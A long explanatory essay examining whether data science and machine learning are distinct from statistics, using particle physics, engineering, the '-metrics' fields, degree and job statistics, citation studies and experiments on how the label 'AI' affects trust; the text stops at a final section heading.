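Barlow was speaking at one of the PHYSTAT meetings, which Louis Lyons and two colleagues began in 2000 to bring physicists and statisticians together. Half of the invited speakers in 2003 were statisticians, according to CERN Courier, a magazine about particle physics, and Efron gave the keynote address. The series had held 22 workshops and conferences by its 25th anniversary. CERN Courier's *PhyStat turns 25* (2025) reports the statistician Mikael Kuusela's view that the use of statistics in particle physics had become a subfield, "phystatistics", with its own problems and methods. He also said that ideas had travelled in both directions, with statisticians adopting some methods that physicists developed first.

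### Machine learning under an older name

Physicists began trying out neural networks in the late 1980s. Denby (1992), in *The Use of Neural Networks in High Energy Physics*, counted two presentations on them at a workshop in 1990 and 25 at the next one, in 1992. The workshops were called "Artificial Intelligence in High-Energy and Nuclear Physics". According to CERN Courier's *The rise of deep learning* (2018), the organisers later broadened the topics and changed the name to "Advanced Computing and Analysis Techniques". By 2017 machine learning was again the main subject, but the name stayed the same.

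Most physicists called these methods "multivariate analysis", because they combine many measured variables instead of considering one at a time. Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson (2018) write in *Deep Learning and Its Application to LHC Physics* that people outside physics would call the same techniques machine learning. The standard software also had the older name, and *TMVA 4* (Hoecker, Speckmayer and colleagues, 2007) described it as a "Toolkit for Multivariate Data Analysis" whose methods were "based on machine learning techniques".

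"Multivariate analysis" was a statisticians' term, and T. W. Anderson had published a standard textbook on it in 1958. Physicists gave new computing methods this old statistical name, which is the reverse of what people accuse data scientists of doing. In *Advanced Analysis Methods in High Energy Physics*, Pushpalatha Bhat of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, presented neural networks as multivariate analysis. She listed them after histograms and nearest-neighbour methods, and wrote that they had "deep statistical underpinnings" despite their inspiration from biology.

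Bhat's main example was the measurement of the top quark's mass by two Fermilab teams, CDF and DØ, in the 1990s. CDF's detector picked up about 53% of a product that signals a top quark, while DØ's picked up only 20%. DØ still came close to CDF's precision by combining several variables, using a neural network and a likelihood method side by side.

Decision trees followed a similar path. In 2004, Roe, Yang and colleagues found in *Boosted Decision Trees as an Alternative to Artificial Neural Networks* that boosted trees identified particles better than neural networks did in simulations of MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment. Five of the team worked in physics and one, Ji Zhu, worked in a statistics department. Boosted trees soon became "a primary tool in high energy physics", according to *Boosted decision trees* (2022). Physicists were slower to trust neural networks, according to *Hadron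 Collider Searches for Diboson Resonances* (2018).

Physicists also used the common task framework. In 2014, the team that runs ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN, set a public challenge to pick out simulated Higgs bosons from other events. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and a computer scientist won with a group of neural networks. The challenge brought outsiders' methods into physics, but the entrants and ATLAS's physicists stayed in their own fields.

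### Filtering collisions

Particle physics has kept its name despite its huge volumes of data, which suggests that volume alone does not turn statistics into a different field. Symmetry, a physics magazine, reported in 2012 that each experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider would generate nearly a million petabytes of raw data a year. That would fill about a billion ordinary hard drives, so physicists discard almost all of it.

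A system called the trigger selects which events to keep. In ATLAS, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. Within millionths of a second, custom electronics make the first cut, to fewer than 100,000 events a second, and software then selects about 1,000 of those to record. Triggers have used machine learning since at least 1996, when one experiment in Germany added neural network chips to its trigger.

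This work involves electronics and computing that statistics courses don't usually cover, but it also determines which events are in the sample. If the trigger rejects an unexpected kind of event, no later analysis can recover it, so physicists have to estimate how often the trigger misses what they are looking for, much as a survey statistician has to consider who did not reply.

### Five sigma and the Higgs boson

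In July 2012, ATLAS and another CERN experiment, CMS, announced a new particle that turned out to be the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted in 1964. Each team found an excess of events at about five sigma, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery.

Sigma is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation. Suppose known processes should produce 10,000 events on average. The count typically varies by about the square root of that number, which is 100. If the experiment records 10,500 events, the excess of 500 is five times the usual variation, or five sigma.

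A normally distributed value has about a one in 3.5 million chance of being at least five standard deviations above the average. The calculation counts only the upper tail because a new particle would add events. Counting equally large shortfalls too would double the chance, to about one in 1.7 million.

The figure is the chance of an excess this large if there were no new particle. It is easy to misread as the chance that there is no new particle, which also depends on how plausible the particle was beforehand. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six sigma. Few physicists believed the result, which turned out to be caused by a badly connected cable.

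The five-sigma threshold is so high partly because physicists search in many places. The chance of a three-sigma excess at any one mass is about one in 740, but someone who looks at 100 independent masses has a 13% chance of finding at least one. At five sigma, the chance of finding one among those 100 masses is about one in 35,000. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) identifies these repeated searches as the main original reason for the threshold, and adds that many physicists no longer know this.

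Statisticians have questioned the five-sigma rule because real data rarely follow a textbook distribution so far into the tails. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, replied that particle counts often do, but accepted that errors in the equipment or the theory may not. If such errors are twice as large as physicists estimated, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and the probability that chance alone would produce it is about 20,000 times higher. He suggested a different threshold for each kind of search, such as three sigma for a process that accepted theory predicts and more than eight for neutrinos travelling faster than light.

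Lyons also showed that a result can pass the test and still favour the old theory. Suppose the old theory predicts 10 events and the new one 100, and the experiment records 31. That is more than five sigma above 10, which is enough to reject the old theory under the rule. But 31 events are about 100 million times more probable under the old theory than under the new one.

Physicists themselves conducted much of this argument about the foundations of statistics. The Royal Statistical Society's pictorial timeline of statistics ends with the Higgs discovery at five sigma. Statisticians can reasonably celebrate the discovery as a triumph of their methods, but it was a discovery about particles, and the Nobel Prize for it went to two theoretical physicists, François Englert and Peter Higgs.

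### Likelihood ratios from a neural network

ATLAS has since used neural networks for the statistical inference itself. Physicists want to compute how probable each recorded event is under one theory compared with another. They have no formula for this probability, only programs that simulate collisions and the detector. With one variable per event, they can estimate it from a histogram of simulated events. Guest and colleagues explain that the number of simulated events needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If one variable needs 100 events, ten variables need 100¹⁰. Physicists traditionally reduced each event to a single number, which loses information.

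The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, describes a way around this:

1. Simulate equal numbers of events under theory A and theory B.
2. Train a network to tell them apart by minimising cross-entropy, the loss from logistic regression.
3. With enough data and a good fit, the network's output *s* for an event approaches the probability that the event came from B.
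4. The event is then *s*/(1 − *s*) times as probable under B as under A.

An output of 0.8 means the event is four times as probable under B as under the alternative. A second event with an output of 0.4 has a ratio of 0.67, and multiplying the two ratios gives about 2.7 to 1 in favour of B. Bhat had given the same formula more than twenty years earlier.

ATLAS applied the method to Higgs bosons whose effective mass is far above the usual value. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) reports an expected significance of 1.3 sigma, up from 0.5 sigma in an earlier analysis of the same collisions. Significance usually grows with the square root of the amount of data, so by a rough calculation the old method would have needed about seven times as many collisions to reach 1.3 sigma. The observed significance was 2.5 sigma, well below the threshold for a discovery.

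The method also has a weakness that histograms lack. A badly trained network can bias the result if its output serves directly as a likelihood ratio, whereas one that only sorts events for a histogram makes the result less precise but not wrong. ATLAS therefore averages many networks trained on random resamples of the simulated events, and runs several checks. This takes a lot of computing power. According to *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026), a realistic analysis may require thousands of networks.

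ATLAS presents the method to physicists as an extension of their standard statistical methodology. A library record of the published measurement lists "frequentist statistics" and "machine learning" among its keywords. In the headline of *Cracking open the Higgs shell*, written for the public, ATLAS attributes the result to "AI techniques". All three descriptions are accurate, so the choice between them depended on the audience rather than the calculation.

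### Estimation in engineering

Engineers also developed statistical methods under names of their own. In 1924, Walter Shewhart, a physicist by training who worked for the Bell telephone companies, designed the control chart, which is used to decide when to look for a fault in a factory process. Suppose a machine cuts rods to an average of 10.00 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.06 mm, and an inspector measures four rods every hour. The standard deviation of their average is 0.06/√4, or 0.03 mm. Shewhart set the limits three of these standard deviations either side of the centre, which here gives 9.91 and 10.09 mm. An average of 10.11 mm falls outside the limits, so someone should inspect the machine.

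If nothing is wrong and the averages follow a normal distribution, they fall outside the limits about once in 370 hours. If the machine drifts to 10.06 mm, about 16% of the averages exceed 10.09 mm, so the inspector notices after about six hours on average. Stopping a machine for nothing does far less harm than announcing a particle that does not exist, so a factory can accept three sigma where physicists insist on five. People call this work "statistical quality control". Shewhart was later president of the American Statistical Association, so statisticians have good reason to count him as one of them.

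Their claim is weaker for two methods published in 1960. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Marcian Hoff built a circuit that learned to classify simple patterns. The Widrow–Hoff rule changes each weight by

step size × (target − output) × input

Engineers used stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss to cancel echoes on telephone lines and called it "adaptive filtering". The same procedure fits a line to house prices. For example, if the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. If the target is 9, the error is 3. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 3 × 3 to 2.45, and the output rises to 7.35.

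The same year, Rudolf Kálmán published a method for tracking something that moves, such as a spacecraft, from noisy measurements. The Kalman filter predicts the position, then combines the prediction with a new measurement. If the prediction is 100 metres with a variance of 4, and the measurement is 106 metres with a variance of 8, the estimate moves one third of the way towards the measurement, to 102 metres. Its variance is 2.67, lower than that of the prediction or the measurement.

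Orear had derived the same weighting for physicists two years earlier. Each measurement with normally distributed errors is weighted by one over its variance, here 1/4 and 1/8, which also gives 102. Kálmán showed how to update the estimate efficiently as the object moves and new measurements arrive. Engineers used his method to navigate the Apollo missions to the Moon, and students usually learn it in control engineering courses. Statisticians later adopted it for time series, but they did not claim that navigation was a branch of statistics.

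### Biometrics, econometrics and their relatives

Other groups that applied statistics to one subject did take new names. In 1901, Karl Pearson, Raphael Weldon and Francis Galton founded the journal *Biometrika* for the statistical study of living things, after a dispute with biologists who disliked Pearson's methods. Economists founded the Econometric Society in 1930, and psychologists founded the Psychometric Society in 1935. The Swedish chemist Svante Wold coined "chemometrics" in a grant application in 1971.

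These groups developed methods of their own as well as applying textbook ones. For example, a regression of the quantity of fish sold on the price of fish does not show how buyers respond to price, because a rise in demand also raises the price. Econometricians look for something that affects supply but not demand, such as storms at sea, and use only the price changes it causes. Laboratory scientists seldom have this problem because they can set the conditions themselves.

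Psychometricians study quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as ability. In Georg Rasch's 1960 model, the probability of a correct answer is the sigmoid of a pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Logistic regression and a chatbot's reward model use the same formula, but the people who use it in each field still call their work by different names.

A new name can come before the discipline it supposedly relabels, as "biometrics" did. In 1911, Pearson's biometric laboratory became part of University College London's Department of Applied Statistics, usually regarded as the first university department of statistics. Most people now associate "biometrics" with fingerprints and face recognition, and many of Pearson's successors call themselves biostatisticians.

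Statisticians have long accepted the "-metrics" fields, which weakens the claim that applied statistics never needs a new name. These fields are also poor precedents for complete independence, because econometricians mostly work in economics departments, and many biostatisticians belong to statistical societies and publish in statistics journals.

### A proposal for "data physicists"

In *The Rise of the Data Physicist* (2023), an opinion piece for the American Physical Society, Benjamin Nachman of Berkeley Lab proposed calling people who develop machine learning for particle physics "data physicists", a term he credited to David Shih. He noted that physicists traditionally divide into theorists and experimentalists. The people who develop machine learning fit neither group, since they seldom calculate from first principles or solder detector parts.

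Nachman was frank about his reasons: "Naming delivers clout and legitimacy". Applicants for typical grants had to choose between theory and experiment, and one prestigious award had no category for interdisciplinary work with data. He wanted degrees, permanent posts and money for the group, and complained that physicists often dismissed work as "not real physics" if it borrowed from other fields.

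Nachman's argument closely resembles the one Hammerbacher and Patil gave for the title "data scientist", that existing categories did not fit the people doing the work. But Nachman was asking for recognition within physics rather than a separate discipline. He wanted to keep "physicist" in the name and expected data physicists to have a strong background in physics.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

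In October 2024, the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Some physicists objected that the work was computer science. Hinton said a Nobel Prize in computer science would have suited it better, if one existed.

The case for physics rests on how the networks work. In 1982, Hopfield described a network of units that are each +1 or −1, and gave every arrangement of them an energy, as physicists do for tiny magnets in a material. The energy is the sum, over every pair of units, of their two values multiplied by the weight between them, with the sign reversed. The network stores the pattern (+1, −1, +1) when each weight equals the product of the two values it connects, which gives the pattern an energy of −3. If the last unit flips by mistake, the energy rises to +1. The network flips units whenever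 this lowers the energy, so it flips that unit back and recovers the stored pattern.

Hinton and two colleagues added chance in 1985. In their prize-winning Boltzmann machine, arrangements with lower energy are more probable, following the Boltzmann distribution from physics. They trained the machine by adjusting its weights to make the observed data more probable, which is maximum likelihood, a fitting principle from statistics. Hinton, whose first degree was in psychology, was working in computer science.

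If work belonged to every field whose methods it used, the Boltzmann machine would belong to both physics and statistics. The Nobel Prize in Physics shows that a committee of physicists was willing to count the work as physics, but it doesn't settle which field the work belongs to, because there is no Nobel Prize for statistics or computer science.

Donoho proposed another solution at a 2026 conference in Guiyang, China. He called for a separate Nobel Prize for data science, according to *AI爆火背后，统计学扮演重要角色* ("Behind the AI boom, statistics plays an important role"; Xiao Daxi and He Xinghui, 2026). He argued that public datasets, leaderboards and collaboration were replacing the older sequence of theory, experiment and verification. His description fits AlphaFold well. This program, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won half of the 2024 chemistry prize, predicts the structure of proteins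 and was trained on a public database and tested in a long-running contest. The physics prize is a poor fit because Hopfield and Hinton did their winning work before such leaderboards were common.

### What separates the cases

One possible explanation is that a field with its own object of study keeps its name whatever methods it borrows, while people keep renaming techniques that they use across many subjects. Particle physicists would still study particles if they changed all their statistical methods. Someone who analyses hospital records one year and shop sales the next has no such fixed subject, and may be called a statistician, a data miner or a data scientist.

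Operations research partly supports this. British scientists coined the name shortly before the Second World War, while studying how to use radar. During the war, Patrick Blackett's group found that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones did, and recommended larger convoys. Researchers later applied the same approach to factories, airlines and hospitals, and the work gained other names, including "management science", "decision science" and "analytics". Yet "operations research" is still in use after more than eighty years, so new names need not replace the old one.

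Computer science fits less well. Programmers can apply their techniques to almost anything, but most English-speaking universities have called the subject computer science since the 1960s, despite rivals such as "informatics". Computer scientists study the technique itself, asking what a machine can compute and how fast. Machine learning researchers can say the same about learning from data, but so can statisticians, who study methods of inference for their own sake.

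Statistics itself is the clearest exception. In eighteenth-century Germany, *Statistik* meant the description of states, including their population, trade and armies. Statisticians gradually turned from describing states to developing methods that apply to any subject, but kept the name. When Wu complained that the word was associated with government offices, he was in effect objecting that the profession had not changed its name when its work changed.

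A better explanation is that specialists in data adopt a new name when they need journals, posts or money that existing categories do not provide. Pearson wanted a journal that would print his work, Wold was applying for a grant, and Nachman could not find the right box on a form. Orear needed none of this in 1958, because he already had a job as a physicist and taught statistics to other physicists. This explanation also has a weakness, because people who want money can almost always find a category that does not fit them. It is better at explaining why someone proposes a name than why others accept it.

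Data science is the work of specialists in data, so the usual comparison with physics as a whole is mismatched. Its counterpart in physics is the specialism now called "phystatistics" or "data physics", and its counterpart in economics is econometrics. New names are common for specialisms of this kind.

Statisticians can still fairly conclude from particle physics that neither large datasets nor neural networks require a new name. Physicists had both and used the term "multivariate analysis" for decades. But they could do so because they already had a job title, "physicist". An analyst who isn't tied to a particular field needs some other title, and whether "statistician" fits depends on how much of the job involves databases and software.

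The other side can also fairly conclude that a field can depend on statistics without being part of it. Physicists even invented statistical methods without changing discipline. But particle physics, like astronomy, is a limited precedent, because physicists use likelihood to learn about particles, whereas machine learning researchers and statisticians both study how to learn from data.

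## Records of citations, degrees and occupations

If statistics, machine learning and data science were a single discipline, we would expect their members to take similar degrees, do similar jobs and read one another's papers. Governments and publishers keep records of degrees, jobs and citations that can help test this, although they collect them for other purposes.

### Which degrees lead to which jobs

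The US government publishes a table that links about 2,000 kinds of degree programme to the roughly 700 occupations they prepare people for. *What is data science?* (2024), by the George Mason University statisticians Auerbach, Kepplinger and Rios, uses this table to compare data scientists with every other occupation. The table lists 35 programmes for data scientists and 26 for statisticians, with 14 on both lists. The overlap is therefore 30% of the 47 different programmes (35 + 26 − 14).

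The overlap looks larger from the statisticians' side, because 14 of their 26 programmes also prepare people for data science. Programmes that lead to data science but not to statistics include artificial intelligence, computational science and mathematical biology. Computer programmers overlap less with data scientists, sharing six of their 17 programmes, or 13% of the combined list. Natural sciences managers, who oversee scientific research, share 18 programmes with data scientists, more than statisticians do.

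Auerbach and colleagues then calculated two more elaborate measures. For the first, which concerns preparation, they excluded the occupation of data scientist. They imagined a group of workers with the 35 degrees, gave every remaining occupation the same starting probability, and used Bayes' rule to calculate which one the group probably came from. There was a 50% chance that the workers were natural sciences managers and a 50% chance that they were statisticians or mathematicians. Auerbach and colleagues concluded that people trained in the natural sciences have as much claim to data science as people trained in mathematics and statistics.

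This calculation exaggerates small differences, because it multiplies the evidence from each programme as if the programmes were independent. If the evidence from each of ten programmes favoured one occupation over another by two to one, the combined odds would be 1,024 to one. So the other occupations could have chances of almost zero even if they had a fair amount in common with data science.

The second measure, eigen centrality, is meant to capture an occupation's role among the others. An occupation scores highly if its programmes also prepare people for many other occupations, especially high-scoring ones. Data scientists and statisticians had nearly the same score, and government forecasters expected both occupations to grow quickly. Natural sciences managers also scored highly, but their occupation was growing much more slowly. Auerbach and colleagues concluded that a data scientist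 "serves the same function as a statistician".

The measures give different answers because the first compares the lists of programmes, while the second compares only how well connected each occupation is. Two occupations can be equally well connected without sharing a single programme. The growth forecast was also the main factor separating statisticians from managers, and it is weak evidence of what people do at work. The conclusion about role is therefore weaker than the one about preparation.

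Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge that they treated all programmes as equal and independent. A programme with ten graduates counts as much as one with ten thousand, and two nearly identical programmes count as separate evidence. The table records officials' judgements about which degrees suit which jobs, so it does not show what working data scientists studied.

They also found that statisticians became less central between 2010 and 2020, while data scientists became more central. But data scientists had no occupation code of their own in 2010, so the comparison depends on an official conversion between the old and new categories.

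### Degrees and departments

US universities awarded nearly six times as many bachelor's degrees in statistics and biostatistics in 2020 as in 2010, according to *Undergraduate Statistics Degrees Up 474% Since 2010* (Pierson, 2021). Master's degrees rose by 136% and doctorates by 64%. Steve Pierson, the American Statistical Association's director of science policy, called the period "the decade of statistics". Some leading statisticians worried in the 2010s that data science would make their profession irrelevant, but the growth in degrees gave them little reason to. "Data scientist" became a common job title in the same decade, and this did not stop students from choosing statistics. It may even have attracted them, since a statistics degree is one route to the job.

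American universities awarded 5,408 bachelor's degrees in statistics, 897 in data science and 767 in data analytics in 2022, according to *Data Analytics, Data Science Degrees See Large Increases in 2022* (Pierson, 2023). Two years earlier, they had awarded only 84 in data science and 325 in data analytics. The gap between statistics and data science was proportionally much wider at doctoral level, with 539 doctorates in statistics and 13 in data science, which were the first data science doctorates recorded in the national figures.

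Master's degrees in statistics fell by 15% in 2022, to 3,570. Departments mostly blamed the pandemic, and some reported less interest from Chinese students. Another suggestion was that students had moved to newer, closely related programmes. With several possible causes, one year's fall is weak evidence that data science was taking students from statistics.

The government introduced separate codes for data science and data analytics degrees in the 2019–20 academic year. Before then, the American Statistical Association estimated the number of master's degrees in these fields from three related categories, including business statistics. Some of the later growth may therefore come from universities moving existing programmes to the new codes.

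Several statistics departments have changed their names. Carnegie Mellon's became the Department of Statistics & Data Science in 2017. Writing for the university, Rea (2017) said in *Carnegie Mellon Changes Statistics Department's Name* that statistics there "encompasses the many facets of modern data science". Yale made the same change that year, and Northwestern and the University of California, Los Angeles, did so later. The chair of the University of Central Florida's department linked its new name to an effort to build up "our data science authority", according to UCF's *Department of Statistics Adding Data Science To Its Name*. Temple University's department instead became one of "statistical science" in 2016, as Amstat News reported in *Temple Renames Department to Reflect Discipline's Evolution* (2016).

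Carnegie Mellon's statistics department added "data science" to its name but not "machine learning". The university already had a Machine Learning Department in its School of Computer Science, and the two departments run a joint doctoral programme. The university thus treats data science as a subject that a statistics department can include, and machine learning as a separate but related field.

These are only examples, and the nearest thing to a census counts departments of statistics and data science together. *Peer Analysis*, produced in 2025 by the statistics department at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln when it faced abolition, found that 170 of the 186 American universities in the top category for research had a stand-alone department of statistics or data science. Eight of the other 16 were medical schools. The department was arguing for its survival, so it had a reason to define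 the category broadly. Even so, the count shows that most large research universities still give statisticians a department of their own, separate from computer science.

### The official occupation

The US government gave data scientists their own occupation code in 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* reports 245,900 data scientist jobs in 2024 and projects 34% growth by 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The bureau has counted around 30,000 statisticians in recent years, so the newer title now covers several times as many jobs.

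A separate code is weak evidence of a separate discipline, since the same system gives elementary and middle school teachers different codes. The official descriptions of data scientists and statisticians are hard to tell apart. Data scientists "extract meaningful insights from data", while mathematicians and statisticians "analyze data and apply computational techniques to solve problems". Auerbach and colleagues complained that such descriptions were not much help.

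According to the bureau's longer list of duties, data scientists find out which data are available, collect and clean them, build and test models, present the results in charts and make recommendations to a business. They may take data from other organisations' databases or use software to extract them from websites. Most of these tasks are also on Broman's list of what a good statistician does. But the bureau's list omits designing experiments and stating how uncertain a result is, both of which statisticians regard as central to their work.

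The code also covers more people than its title suggests. O*NET's *Data Scientists*, a page in the Labor Department's database of occupations, lists business intelligence analysts and clinical data managers under the same heading, so some of the 245,900 may never have called themselves data scientists.

Data scientists had a median salary of $112,590 in May 2024, 8% more than the $104,350 median for mathematicians and statisticians, whom the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combines. Data scientists earned more even though they typically need only a bachelor's degree to enter the occupation, while mathematicians and statisticians need a master's. The difference in pay may depend largely on which industries people work in, so it does not show that employers pay more for the title. Data scientists had a median of $128,020 in computer systems design and $108,920 in insurance, a gap more than twice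 as large as the one between the two occupations.

Data scientists also work in many industries and, unlike particle physicists, have no single subject in common. Computer systems design employs 11% of them, and insurance and company headquarters each employ about 10%.

The pay figures come from a survey of employers. The bureau combines answers from three years and leaves out the self-employed, as it explains in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The figures are therefore slow to reflect changes in the mix of jobs employers offer, and they exclude freelance analysts.

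### Studies of data scientists at work

Official categories give one description for everyone in an occupation, but their work can differ. *Data Scientists in Software Teams* (2018), by Miryung Kim and colleagues, reports a survey of 793 people who worked with data at Microsoft and sorts them into nine groups by how they divided their time. The groups included people who mostly prepared data, people who mostly analysed it, people who built the software platforms their colleagues used, and "moonlighters", who did data science as a smaller part of another job.

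The claim that data science is statistics could therefore be true of only some employees at the same company. However, this sample is narrow because it covers a single software company, which probably has more platform builders than a hospital or an insurer.

Job advertisements cover more employers. For a 2018 study, Andrea De Mauro and colleagues collected web advertisements for "big data" jobs and sorted them using software and expert judgement. They identified nine groups of skills and four families of jobs: data scientists, business analysts, developers and engineers. Employers evidently did not use "data scientist" for everybody who handles data. But the study started from "big data" jobs, so it does not test how data scientists differ from statisticians. Advertisements also describe the candidates employers hope to find, who may be more skilled than the people they hire.

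The sociologist Netta Avnoon interviewed data scientists in Israel for *Data Scientists' Identity Work* (2021) and called their attitude to skills "omnivorous". Research on culture uses the term for high-status people who enjoy both opera and pop music. The data scientists took pride in learning from many fields, and in teaching themselves as well as taking formal courses. By contrast, the professions that Abbott described each appealed to their own body of knowledge.

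In *Professionalization via Ambiguity* (2021), Robert Dorschel and Philipp Brandt compared how universities and employers described data scientists. They argued that vagueness about what data scientists do helped the new profession establish itself. A vague title lets a university build a degree from courses it already has, and lets an employer fit the job to its own needs. This would help explain why the title has stayed in use despite the long dispute over its definition.

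Both studies are about how people present an occupation, so neither can show how much of the daily work is statistical. They suggest that data scientists set themselves apart by their breadth, which they could do even if all their methods came from statistics.

### Citations between the fields

Citations partly show whose work researchers use. In *Statistics in everyone's backyard*, Wang, Tong and Wang (2021) followed 9,338 papers that five leading statistics journals published from 1995 to 2018. Together with the papers that cited them, the data contained 273,694 papers, of which 190,191 (69%) were from outside statistics and mathematics. This share is conservative, because the researchers counted many papers on econometrics and bioinformatics as statistics or mathematics. Papers from other fields made up less than half of the citations in the early years and more than half by the end.

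A few methods account for much of this influence. The most cited paper, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, explains how to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses at once. It had 46,899 citations, and Tibshirani's paper on the lasso had 16,905. Statisticians and outsiders mostly agreed about which papers mattered. One exception was a method for correcting the bias that arises when journals prefer positive results, which ranked 19th among outsiders and 1,520th among statisticians and mathematicians.

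Among the most popular statistical topics, biologists cited work on false discoveries especially often, and social scientists and economists cited work on causal inference. Computer scientists favoured penalised regression, which includes the lasso, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing samples from complicated probability distributions. Both are common in machine learning, so computer scientists do use research from statistics journals.

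The study cannot show how much other fields depend on statistics, because a paper enters the data only if it cites one of the five journals. If 1,000 machine learning papers did so, they would make up half of a field that published 2,000 papers but only 1% of one that published 100,000. Wang and colleagues also left out the statistics papers' citations of other fields, because they wanted to measure the influence of statistics on those fields. If statisticians now borrow more from machine learning than they contribute to it, these data would not show it.

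Counting by journal also produces odd results. Friedman and Breiman were both statisticians, but Friedman published gradient boosting in the *Annals of Statistics*, one of the five journals, while Breiman published random forests in the journal *Machine Learning*. The count therefore includes citations to Friedman's paper as influence from statistics but excludes citations to Breiman's.

Other researchers have counted citations in both directions, but between different groups:

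- Varin, Cattelan and Firth (2013), in *Statistical Modelling of Citation Exchange Between Statistics Journals*, studied 47 statistics journals in 2010. They ranked the journals with the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. On average, 40% of a journal's references to work from the previous ten years went to journals on the list.
- Morgan Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, compared AI with whole disciplines. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. The database they used treats statistics as part of mathematics.
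- *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined 573,126 citations among researchers in machine learning, computer vision and language technology.

None of these studies separately measures citations between machine learning conferences and statistics journals. Varin and colleagues found that about 60% of the references went to journals outside their list, but those included journals in econometrics, engineering and probability, which they had removed to keep the list uniform. To measure citations between the two fields, researchers would need to count all the references in each, allow for the fields' different sizes, and include conference papers, where much of machine learning appears. They would also have to decide how to classify the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in which people from both fields publish.

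Even if machine learning researchers seldom cited statisticians, that alone would not put them in different disciplines, because specialists within one discipline may also seldom cite one another. *How Does Research Evolve?* compares the actual number of citations with the number expected if researchers chose papers at random. If 30% of the available papers were about vision and vision researchers gave 75% of their citations to them, the ratio would be 2.5. The three research communities in the study cited their own work 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected and generally cited one another less than expected, although people usually regard all three as parts of AI.

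### The spread of AI through the sciences

Many papers in other disciplines now mention AI. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, searched the abstracts of more than 77 million papers from 1985 to 2022. They started with obvious terms such as "machine learning" and "deep neural network", used software to find related words, and asked experts to remove misleading ones. They dropped "convolutional" because it has other uses in mathematics, and "ML" because it also means millilitre. A paper counted as engaged with AI if its abstract contained at least one term on the final list.

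The share of such papers rose by 1,293%, to nearly 9% in 2022, which implies it was about 0.6% in 1985. Tanaka reports growth in all 20 fields, ranging from 275% in agricultural and food sciences to 2,402% in engineering, with mathematics at 422%. These percentages depend heavily on the starting share. A field that went from 0.1% to 2.5% would have grown by 2,400%, while one that went from 4% to 20% would have grown by only 400%.

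Duede and colleagues point out that their yes-or-no count does not distinguish papers that develop AI from papers that use it or discuss its ethics. The count also detects words instead of procedures, which limits its use in the dispute over names. If two doctors fit the same logistic regression, and one calls it regression while the other calls it machine learning, only the second doctor's paper counts. A physics paper whose abstract mentioned only "multivariate analysis" would not count either. Some of the growth may therefore be a change of vocabulary, and the keyword count cannot show how much.

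Duede and colleagues also compared the content of the papers. They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. They then averaged the lists for the AI papers and for the other papers in each field, and measured how similar the two averages were. In 16 of the 20 fields, the two groups became less similar between 1985 and 2022. In physics, for example, their similarity fell by 5%, while the AI papers became 29% more similar to AI papers in computer science. Duede and colleagues compared this to oil and water, because AI work was spreading through each field's journals without mixing well with the other research there.

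The averages suggest a smaller separation. Across all fields and years, a field's AI papers had a similarity of 0.94 to the field's other papers and 0.71 to computer science's AI papers. A typical physics paper that uses AI therefore still resembles other physics papers much more than it resembles AI papers in computer science. Statistics was not one of the 20 fields, so the study does not show whether statisticians' AI papers have drifted away from the rest of their subject.

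Neuroscientists who work with AI collaborate within a confined part of their field and publish in a small set of dedicated journals, according to *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023). Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues found in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) that the people who develop AI techniques rarely collaborate with those who apply them. They counted statistics among the fields where the techniques first developed, alongside computer science and mathematics, which would place statisticians with the developers.

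## What the label changes: experiments and legal definitions

Unlike a count of keywords, an experiment can show whether the choice of name makes a difference, because researchers can describe the same system to everyone and change only the name. Lawmakers also have to decide which systems a name such as "AI" covers, and their decision can determine whether a bank or an employer has any legal duties when it uses a given system.

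### Ten names for one system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer et al., 2022) reports two online studies of how people see software that makes decisions. In the first, 397 people each judged a system under one of ten names, including "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model". The name changed how people perceived the system's properties, such as its complexity.

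In the second study, 622 people considered two decisions at work, assigning tasks and evaluating an employee's performance. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system with one of six names. When the system evaluated performance, people rated it much higher under the statistical name than under "artificial intelligence". Its average rating was 4.05 for fairness, compared with 3.00, and 3.67 for trust, compared with 2.48.

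This advantage disappeared when the system assigned tasks, and "statistical model" had the lowest ratings of all the terms. A company therefore could not count on winning trust by renaming its AI "statistics". People may find statistics a sensible way to measure performance but an odd way to assign work.

The names had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural justice, the fairness of the process behind a decision. The type of decision also affected people's ratings more than the name did.

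The comparison between "AI" and "statistics" is also imperfect, because only one of the two names included the word "sophisticated". The samples were modest, with about 40 people per name in the first study and about 90 per decision-maker in the second. Langer and colleagues also cared about wording because two laboratories testing trust in identical software, one calling it an "algorithm" and the other "AI", may get different results and wrongly conclude that the first finding failed to replicate.

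### "AI-powered" televisions

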